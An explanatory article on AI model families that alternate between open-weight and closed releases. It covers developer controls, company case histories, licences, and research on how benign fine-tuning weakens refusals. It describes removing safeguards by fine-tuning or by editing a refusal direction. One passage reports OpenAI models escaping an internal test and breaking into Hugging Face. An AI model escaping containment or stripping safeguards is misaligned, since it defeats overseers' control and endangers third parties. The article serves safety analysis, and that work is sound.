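# Safety when a model family alternates between open and closed releases

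## Open and closed release, and what each lets a developer do later

Companies that build large AI models release them in two main ways. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify them. In a closed release, the developer keeps the parameters private and offers access through a service that it or its partners run. A model family is a set of successive or sibling versions from one developer that share a name, and often training data, methods or weights. Some developers, including Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, have switched between open and closed releases from one version to the next. Each switch changes what the developer can still do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

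### Weights, services and fine-tunes

A language model's weights, or trained parameters, are a very long list of numbers that hold what it has learned. The model turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. During training, a program shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next fragment, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Running the model requires the weights, the tokenizer (the tool that cuts text into fragments), a description of the architecture and some code. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with exactly these things.

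In a hosted service, the model's weights stay on the provider's machines. Users send requests through a chat window or an application programming interface (API) and receive only the answer. They cannot see the steps in between, which may involve filters and more than one model. This makes the model harder for scientists to study, but it helps with safety because the provider can quickly add a filter or replace the model without users having to install anything.

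A fine-tune is a version of a finished model, called the base model, that someone has trained further on new data. The steps are the same as in the original training, but on a much smaller scale: load the weights, feed in examples of the wanted behaviour (a few thousand legal drafts, say), measure the error, adjust the weights slightly, and save the result. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 3.25 terabytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Other methods need less hardware, such as low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original block of weights *W* fixed and learns a small correction. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 8 means learning 65,536 numbers instead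 of 16.8 million.

A derivative is any model that someone makes from another model's weights by fine-tuning, merging, compression or editing. A fork is a line of derivatives that other people maintain independently of the original developer.

Fine-tuning can also remove some safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use. Some safeguards run outside the model, such as a filter on its answers, and anyone who holds the weights can leave them out. Others are trained into the weights, such as refusing requests for help with a weapon. Removing these takes a little more work, but further training can do it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in the weights survives further training or editing by others.

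### The range between closed and open

Few releases are fully open or fully closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version with seven. At the most closed level, no outsider can use the model. Hosted access is more open and lets people use the model through a particular application, such as Midjourney's image generator. An API is more open still and lets customers build the model into their own software.

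The next step is fine-tuning through a service, where customers supply the data and the provider keeps the resulting weights on its own servers. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a 2026 post, argues that this captures most of the benefits of openness while letting the provider monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. The company sells such a service, so it has an interest in the argument, but the fact that customers never hold the weights does support its claim about control. The post also concedes that customers who can fine-tune a model can push it further towards misuse than customers who can only query it.

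With a gated download, the developer vets applicants before giving them the weights. Solaiman considers this an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share things within their circles and the developer cannot fully monitor what they pass on, though it still slows the spread. Open-weight releases, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, make the weights available to everyone. The most open projects, of which there are few, also publish their training data and code.

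Engineers have looked for ways to release a model while keeping control of it. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers, tie the model to certified hardware, or encrypt the weights so that they work only on inputs the developer has processed. Casper and colleagues find that none of these methods is ready. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, hardware locks need specialised equipment, and the encryption schemes can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than needed.

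A developer can also move along the range on purpose, through a staged release. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although news reports and companies often use the two interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition of open-source AI. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) summarises that definition as requiring the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about the data, all under open-source licences. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether information about the data should be enough. Llama does not meet the definition either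 way, because Meta restricts its use by licence and does not publish the training code.

The distinction hardly matters for control, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. It matters more to downstream users. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that an organisation with only the weights can keep training the model it has, but cannot rebuild that model with different data or a new architecture. If the developer then stops publishing, the organisation may be in a dead end.

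### What openness is good for

Outsiders can check an open-weight model thoroughly. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list audits for bugs and biases, and comparison of the developer's claims with the model's behaviour. Some research needs the weights themselves. Thinking Machines credits direct study of open weights for the discovery that trained refusals are shallow. Researchers found that they could remove refusals by editing a single direction in the model's internal activity, a finding that matters to developers of closed models as well as open ones.

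Openness also lets people with modest budgets adapt a model to needs that its developer ignored, such as a minority language or medical note-taking. They can run it on their own machines, which keeps sensitive data in house and, as Solaiman and colleagues add, guarantees that the version they tested doesn't change. A provider also can't cut off their access.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts published models (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their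 own infrastructure, so that no attacker data or credentials left it. The incident shows how open weights can help defenders, though an attacker with the same weights would have met just as little resistance.

Hardware limits who can get these benefits directly. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B locally, even at reduced precision, required eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Some small models can run on a personal computer. Anyone without the hardware for a large model can rent the hardware or use a copy of the model that another company hosts.

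### Which controls the developer holds

The table compares what a developer can do after release at four points on the range.

| Control | Hosted service | Fine-tuning through a service | Gated download | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model | Yes, for every user at once | Yes; the provider holds the fine-tunes too | Only by issuing a new version, which holders may ignore | Only by issuing a new version, which users may ignore |
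| Filter inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, and it can screen training data | No; holders can switch off any filter supplied | No; users can switch off any filter supplied |
| Ban accounts | Yes | Yes | Can turn away new applicants, but not stop people who have the files | No |
| Read logs | Yes | Yes, including training jobs | Knows whom it approved, not what they do | Download counts at most |
| Withdraw access | Yes | Yes | From future applicants only | From its own download page only |

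A "yes" here means that the developer has the control, though it can fail. People get past the guardrails of hosted models with cleverly worded prompts, and Tse and colleagues note that customers have also used fine-tuning services to override guardrails. A "no" has an exception, because developers of open-weight models often run a hosted copy themselves, as DeepSeek does, and have every control in the first column over that copy. But those controls reach only the users who choose the hosted copy, and a user whom the developer bans can download the weights instead.

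### Why nobody can take weights back

The most important boundary in the table is between the services and the downloads. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) marks the same place in red on its own diagram of the range, because release is irreversible from there on. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any later date but cannot close it again.

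Two OpenAI models show the difference. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published that August. When Casper and colleagues compared the two models, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. If it had needed a safety fix for a harmful behaviour or weakness, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and hoped that people switched.

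Developers have tried to withdraw weights after releasing them, but other people had already made copies. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had by then downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere. Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech generator, on 25 August 2025, and on 5 September it removed the code for the text-to-speech version after finding uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". A community page called *vibevoice-models* still links to a copy of the largest version that someone uploaded the day before the removal.

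Deleting a model from the big hosting sites does little to stop determined misusers, but Bengio and colleagues regard it as a significant barrier to casual ones, who may not know where else to look.

A closed release preserves a developer's later options only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Theft would have the same effect, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

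A developer who waits can still choose between open and closed release, but publishing the weights removes that choice. Thinking Machines adds that a model that is risky to release today may be less risky once defenders have prepared. In the meantime, everyone who would have used the weights goes without them.

Because publication is final, a developer has to weigh the risks beforehand. Developers often look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Thinking Machines published its Inkling models in 2026 on the basis of a finding that they probably added no material risk. As Bengio and colleagues observe, the weakness of this test is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. A developer may also set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or withhold release.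 It makes an advance commitment if, before testing a model, it publishes a rule for which results lead to which release status.

### Four ways a status can change

- Open, then closed: the developer publishes the weights of one version and offers the next only as a service. It gains every control in the table over the new version and recovers none over the old one.
- Closed, then open: the developer offers one version as a service and publishes the weights of the next. It keeps its controls over the hosted version and gives up nearly all of them over the new one.
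- Delayed opening: the developer hosts a version for a time and then publishes the weights of that same version, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It loses controls that it was already using on that very model, except over people who stay with the hosted copy.
- Withdrawal: the developer takes down weights that it has already published. It stops downloads from its own page and gains no control over the copies that people have.

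One model family can go through several kinds of release. OpenAI published GPT-2, offered its successor GPT-3 through an API, and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025, six years after GPT-2.

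## Model families that have changed release status

News reports use phrases like "going closed" for two different events. In a reversal, a developer's newest flagship model is closed where the previous one was open-weight, or the other way round. In a split by size, the developer publishes the weights of a generation's small models and offers the large ones only through a service. Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI have each done both. People who build on the weights still get new models after a split, though weaker ones than the developer sells. After a reversal to closed, they may get no new models.

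### Meta: Llama and Muse

Meta gave the first Llama, in February 2023, only to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had leaked a copy. With Llama 2 that July, it let almost anyone download the weights, and it did the same with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the case that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made for this policy in 2024. He argued that open models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies and spread the technology more safely. He also pointed out that Meta did not depend on selling access to models, so publishing Llama cost it no revenue. But he also said on a podcast at the time that a significant change in what models could do might make it unsafe to publish them.

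On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg moved closer to withholding some of Meta's models from open release. In an essay on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about new safety risks and "careful about what we choose to open-source". He gave no date or level of ability at which Meta would stop publishing models, so a company with a product built on Llama could not plan around the statement.

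Eight months later, on 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, the first from its new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. People could use it on meta.ai and in the Meta AI app, and selected partners could try an API. Fortune (2026) observed that this limited access made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), gives no reason for keeping the weights private. It says the model fell within safe margins "given its deployment context", and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 28 April, calls the remaining risk acceptable "for release in Meta AI". Both judgements concern a hosted model, so they do not show whether Meta would have found the risk of publishing the weights acceptable.

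Llama users learned of the change when Muse Spark launched. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg made a vague promise on Threads that the Muse family would include new open models. The older Llama weights remained available, and Meta's developer site still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models.

Two hosted updates followed. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) covered version 1.1 on 9 July, and LLM Reference's catalogue entry *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) dates version 1.2 to 5 August and lists its weights as not released. On 10 August, Meta partly changed course by publishing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Meta made it by distilling Muse Spark, which means training a smaller model to imitate the larger one.

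Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models had to compete with Chinese ones (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Nolan also suggests that openness might help Meta regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, a motive Zuckerberg did not give. Meta promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

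Meta took a little over nine weeks to keep that promise. In the meantime, on 2 September, it released Muse Spark 1.3 without having decided whether to publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the plan for 1.2 had not changed. On 12 October Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without saying what it would do with the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

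Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, whose name does not show its version. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that, because it appeared after 1.3, many observers suspected safety training had broken the model. Lambert thought it was much more likely a retrained 1.2, and Meta's engineers confirm this in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The open model is the August model with extra safety training, and it was built from the same pretrained model as the hosted 1.3.

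Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and that two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it. Meta offered the model for download and also arranged for outside companies such as Together AI and Groq to host copies.

Muse Wonder stayed closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). The performance reason is hard to interpret, because publishing a model's weights does not make it perform worse. Wang may have meant Meta's lead over competitors.

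### Alibaba: Qwen

Alibaba has published Qwen weights since 2023. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Qwen had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face and overtaken Llama as the site's most downloaded model family.

Accounts differ on when Alibaba began to close its best models. Jordamøn names Qwen3-Max, in September 2025, as the first major Qwen model to launch without open weights. But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an August 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, dates the practice to January 2025, when the hosted Max line began. The two dates are compatible because in April 2025 Alibaba published the weights of the whole first set of Qwen3 models, including the largest, with 235 billion parameters. The closed Max model of January could therefore be seen as an exception, whereas after September the flagships stayed closed for nearly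 a year.

By spring 2026, Alibaba was dividing its releases between open and closed models. Within three days it launched an upgraded image generator, the multimodal Qwen3.5-Omni and the agent model Qwen3.6-Plus, all without weights. It published the weights of the smaller Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but its next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, was closed. Alibaba told users that it would keep offering open models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable ones for paying customers. This was clearer notice than Llama users got, although Alibaba didn't say which sizes would stay open.

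Neither Jordamøn nor The Batch reports a safety reason for the closures. Jordamøn points to Alibaba's target of $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue within five years. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an earlier article in The Batch, notes that Alibaba also began to charge for its coding tool and that the Qwen team had changed leaders. It infers that the company now wanted revenue from its best models more than reach. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described open and closed releases as complementary because developers who run an open Qwen model locally still need cloud computing for production work.

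Alibaba previewed its flagship Qwen3.8-Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, at a conference in Shanghai, offered it through its API on 2 August 2026, and published the weights within a week, according to The Batch. Alibaba had not released the weights of any earlier Max model. The preview came days after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a large open-weight model. According to The Batch, Moonshot and Z.AI had been trading the lead in open models while Alibaba kept its best models closed. Competition is the obvious explanation for Alibaba's decision to publish the weights, but this is an inference.

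The published Qwen3.8-Max handles only text, while the hosted version also accepts images and video. The published version also does not support the full million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A customer who relies on either feature cannot replace Alibaba's service by downloading the weights. When The Batch wrote about the release, Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's testing and limits.

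### OpenAI: from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. On 14 February 2019 it announced the model and published only the smallest size. It said it was withholding the larger sizes for fear that people would use them for fake news articles, impersonation and spam, and that it would discuss the strategy again in six months. It published the second size in May and the third in August. On 5 November it published the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders waiting for the larger models therefore had an explanation and a rough timetable.

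OpenAI reversed its policy with GPT-3. When it opened its API in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. The first was that selling access would help pay for its research. It also said that most outsiders could not afford to run such a large model, and that a service would let it respond to misuse. That September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. GPT-2 stayed available, and OpenAI went on publishing other kinds of models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper in 2022, but it released no new open-weight language model for more than five years.

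OpenAI gave unusually long notice of its return to open-weight releases. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's open-weight R1 drew worldwide attention, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. On 31 March he announced that an open-weight model would come within months, and the company asked developers what they wanted from it. He postponed the release in June and again in July, the second time for further safety tests. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August, and Altman presented them as a foundation for others to use, built in the United States on democratic values.

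Two days later OpenAI launched its new flagship, GPT-5, as a hosted model only, so its best models remained closed despite the release of gpt-oss. In October 2025 the company added gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of fine-tunes that check content against a policy the user writes. In August 2026 OpenAI still kept its most advanced models closed, as did Anthropic and Google, according to Nolan. That October Lambert rated Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", which suggests that OpenAI had not since released an open model close to its best closed ones.

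### Mistral, xAI and Wan

The French company Mistral has switched between open and closed releases more often than any of these. It became known for the open-weight Mistral 7B in September 2023, offered its first Mistral Large only as a service in February 2024, and published the weights of Mistral Large 2 that July under a research licence. It kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025, then published Mistral Large 3 under a standard open-source licence that December. In October 2026 it announced Mistral Large 4. The weights were not out when Lambert wrote on 17 October. On 21 October, Kitson described the model as a release meant to challenge Chinese dominance in open weights.

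Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and offered the next versions as hosted services. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2.5, which newer hosted models had already surpassed.

Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its Wan video generators with hardly any notice. It had published Wan 2.1 and 2.2 with full weights, and people downloaded them more than 30 million times. It then launched Wan 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7 only through its API. More than a hundred developers supported a request on the code-hosting site GitHub to know whether Alibaba would release the 2.5 weights. It had not done so by April 2026, when Jordamøn described the case. People were still using fine-tunes and compressed copies of the older open weights on the creative platform Civitai.

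### How the licences changed

Developers that publish weights also set the terms for using them, and these terms have changed even between open-weight versions. Apache 2.0, which appears several times in the table, is a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and modification with few conditions.

| Release | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (February 2023) | Research licence | No commercial use; researchers had to apply |
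| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need separate permission; no use of outputs to improve other language models |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Meta's own | Same user limit; developers may train other models on outputs if they put "Llama" in the name |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Meta's own | Same user limit; no licence for individuals or companies based in the EU |
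| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Few |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Few |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | Apache 2.0 | Few |
| Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Alibaba's own | Large users must credit the model; companies that sell model access or coding assistants built on it need a separate licence above $50 million in yearly revenue |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Meta's own | Companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate licence to build products on it; products must display "Built with Muse"; users must accept a use policy |

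In 2026 Meta and Alibaba each put its small model under Apache 2.0 and wrote a stricter licence for its large one. The revenue limits are mainly commercial. Lambert explains that developers of open models use them to get a share of what other companies earn by hosting the model. But the limits can also surprise ordinary users. A retailer with revenue of $30 million a month and a few million customers could build a chatbot on Llama 3.1 for free, but would need a separate agreement with Meta to move it to Muse Spark Open.

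Meta's use policy is the part of the Muse licence that relates most clearly to safety, but it offers weak protection. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. The terms also cover derivatives and the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a developer may safely use those outputs to train another model.

A new licence for later versions does not affect older ones. Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so anyone with a copy of Wan 2.2 or gpt-oss keeps the right to use and modify it whatever the developer does next.

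### Reversals, and splits by size or age

Few developers have changed the release status of their most capable model. OpenAI closed its flagship language model in 2020, and Meta closed its flagship in April 2026. Alibaba closed its flagship with Qwen3-Max and opened it again with Qwen3.8-Max, though the open release lacks some features. The releases of gpt-oss, Muse Glimmer and the small Qwen3.6 models were not reversals in this sense, because their developers opened smaller models while keeping their most capable ones closed.

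Muse Spark Open is far too large to count as a small sibling, but Meta had already launched two newer models when it published the weights in October 2026. This is a split by age, in which the developer sells its latest model and publishes an older one, as xAI did with Grok 2.5. Headlines about Meta's return to open source are right that it publishes large models again, but unlike the Llama models, Muse Spark Open was not the best model Meta had released at the time.

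Closing a family's large models while releasing its small ones may not keep a given level of ability behind a service for long. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and The Batch's August article gives scores on it for three Qwen models. Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, scored 47, and its successor, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 58. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model that runs on a consumer machine, scored 52, five points more than Qwen3.7-Max, which was at most about four months older. The index measures economically useful work, not dangerous abilities, which may reach small models faster or slower. Still, a developer that closes a large model for safety can't assume that its next small model will be weaker.

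### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Developers have given safety as their main reason in only a few of these cases. OpenAI did so for GPT-2 in 2019, and its staged release was consistent with that reason. Zuckerberg did so in July 2025, but he spoke in general terms and before there was a model to which they could apply. Wang mentioned security alongside performance in a remark about Muse Wonder. Alibaba's explanation was about which model sizes suit developers and which ones customers pay for.

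In 2024, Zuckerberg said that Meta could afford to publish Llama because it didn't sell access to models. By 2026 Meta ran a paid API, and *Meta Introduces Muse Wonder AI Model To Enable Advanced Agent Tasks* (Faridi, 2026) describes Muse Wonder as part of a push for subscription income outside advertising. By Zuckerberg's reasoning, then, Meta had acquired a commercial motive to close its best models at about the time it closed them. The safety reason could still be true, because a more capable model is both more dangerous to publish and more valuable to sell. Since both motives favor a closed release, an outsider can't tell from the release alone which one prevailed.

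In September, Meta judged Muse Spark 1.3 safe enough to host but had not decided whether to release the weights, so the tests behind the hosted launch had not settled that question. Further testing, the market or both may have been holding up the decision.

Zuckerberg's later statements conflict less with keeping Muse Wonder closed than they seem to. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* describes a podcast interview in which he criticised laboratories that train more advanced models and then do not release them. Kitson sees a contrast with Meta's own conduct, but Zuckerberg was objecting to models that the public cannot use at all, and people can use Muse Wonder through Meta's service.

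Regulation is another possible motive. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, and Kitson presents Muse Spark Open as a way to benefit from this exemption. But it does not cover models that pose systemic risk, and Constantin points out that a frontier release falls into that class. The law therefore gives Meta more reason to publish small models than large ones.

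Reasons for opening are easier to compare because they are similar. Altman and Zuckerberg both spoke of wide access and American leadership after Chinese open-weight models had gained ground. Alibaba opened its flagship just after Moonshot released a better one. Developers also gave more notice of openings (four months for gpt-oss and nine weeks for Muse Spark 1.2) than of closures. Companies can be expected to give more notice of good news, but this means that people who depend on the next set of weights get the least notice when they most need time to prepare.

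There have been only a handful of reversals in seven years, too few to separate their causes. Meta's closure in April 2026 coincided with a new research group, new leadership, a rebuilt training process and a new source of income, any of which might have been enough to cause it. It is also impossible to tell from the record whether a change of status raised or lowered misuse, because the models released before and after each switch also differed in ability, and several of the switches are only months old. A fair comparison would need developers that kept one policy throughout, as Anthropic has with closed models, and a measure of harm that does not depend on what each company chooses to report.

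## What happens to fine-tunes and forks when the next version is closed

Suppose a small company sells clinics a program that turns a doctor's dictation into tidy notes. In 2025 it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,600 sample notes, and it runs the result on its own server so that patient data stays in house. In April 2026 Meta launches Muse Spark without weights. The program still works, but the company won't get the upgrade it was counting on. It can stay on the old weights, move to the hosted successor, change to another model family, or join a fork that someone else maintains.

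### The four choices

Staying with its current model is easiest for the company at first. It keeps its server, its licence and full control of the model, and its earlier safety tests still apply because the weights haven't changed. It can also train the model further. The difficulties come later, as the model falls behind competitors' and the company has to find and fix weaknesses by itself. Waiting also turned out to be useful, though nobody could count on that in April. The company could have had the small Muse Glimmer by August, but Muse Spark Open, in October, would probably have been too large for its server.

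If the company moves to the hosted successor, it can't use its existing fine-tune. A low-rank correction *BA* works only when added to the weights *W* it was trained for, and Muse Spark has different weights, which customers never receive. The company would have to recreate the behaviour with written instructions, or through a fine-tuning service if Meta offered one. It would get a stronger model and whatever filters and monitoring Meta runs, but it would have to keep repeating its safety tests because Meta can change the model at any time. Meta updated Muse Spark in July and again in August, so results from a May test might no longer have applied. The company would pay for use instead of hardware, and dictation would be processed off-site, which some clinics may not allow. In April the company probably couldn't have switched, because Meta was offering the API only to selected partners.

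If the company changes to another family, it can reuse the sample notes and test questions, but it has to train again because the trained weights don't carry over. It also has to repeat every safety test, because models differ a lot before anyone fine-tunes them. In an experiment described below, Llama 3.1 8B went along with 0.7% of harmful requests and Mistral's Ministral 8B with 24.3%. The company also has to check the licence. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, warns that open-weight licences are increasingly custom-written and that some forbid using a model's outputs to improve a competing model. Such a term could rule out the shortcut of having the old model write training examples for the new one. The new family may close too, since Alibaba had already closed its flagships when Meta closed Muse Spark.

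Joining a fork changes the company's setup the least, since the same software and hardware will usually run it and other people maintain it. The company then depends on how those people changed the weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, describes organisations that must decide whether to deploy, block or patch a model without a full account of how its supplier made it. Meta's own tests don't establish that a fork is safe. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a safety evaluation covers one particular model, so a model may pass while its derivatives would fail, and that no mechanism ensures anyone tests those derivatives before use. A fork's maintainers can refine Llama 3.1, but a true successor would need a new and very expensive training run.

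### How harmless training data weakens refusals

Under three of these choices, the company runs a fine-tuned model, and it may do so under the hosted option too if it uses a fine-tuning service. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it and the training data contains nothing harmful.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's safety training. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, a similar dataset,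 weakened safety somewhat less. When the researchers mixed as many as 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share fell to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

Those models are long out of date, but the problem has persisted. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models from 2024 and 2025, using five harmless datasets: Alpaca, Dolly, and one set each of coding instructions, school maths problems and medical exam questions. Most were low-rank fine-tunes on 1,600 examples, and the researchers repeated each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds. They then measured harmful compliance, the share of 288 harmful requests that a model helps with. This share rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 fine-tunes.

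| Model | Harmful compliance before fine-tuning | Fine-tunes where it rose by 10 points or more | Range in those fine-tunes | Range in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% | 1.7–15% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% | 0.3–8.3% |
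| Qwen3 14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% | 0.7–11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights trained | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 54–84% | None |
| Qwen3 8B, all weights trained | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 41–71% | None |

Most of the difference comes from the kind of data. Low-rank training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 fine-tunes of the seven main models, and training on the coding instructions did so in 15 of 21. The maths problems and medical questions mostly left refusals unchanged, though the maths problems raised OLMo 2's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. The random seed also matters. Fine-tunes that differed only in seed were typically 5 points apart, and in one case 26.

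Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause by testing whether fine-tuned models no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or still distinguish them but refuse less. They trained a probe on each original model, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to label a request harmful or harmless. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to every fine-tune of that model, both at the end of the user's request and at the last position before the answer begins. At each point they measured the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of the scores, and divided this by the original model's figure.

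At the end of the request, the ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 fine-tunes, so the distinction between harmful and harmless requests was intact even in models that helped with most harmful requests. Just before the answer, the ratio fell to a median of 0.38 in the fine-tunes with weakened refusals, against 0.87 in the rest. The information is still there but has less effect on how the answer starts, which suggests that repairing these models wouldn't require teaching them again what is harmful. However, a probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

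This is fairly good news for the clinic company, since its sample notes probably resemble the medical questions more than they resemble Alpaca. But it shouldn't assume that narrow data is safe. Cao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's refusals held up after training on the maths problems, while *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in the same model after low-rank training on the same problems. Different training settings could explain the conflict, because Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. The company can only find out whether its own fine-tune is safe by testing it, and it has to test again each time it retrains.

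### The case for an old version that stays the same

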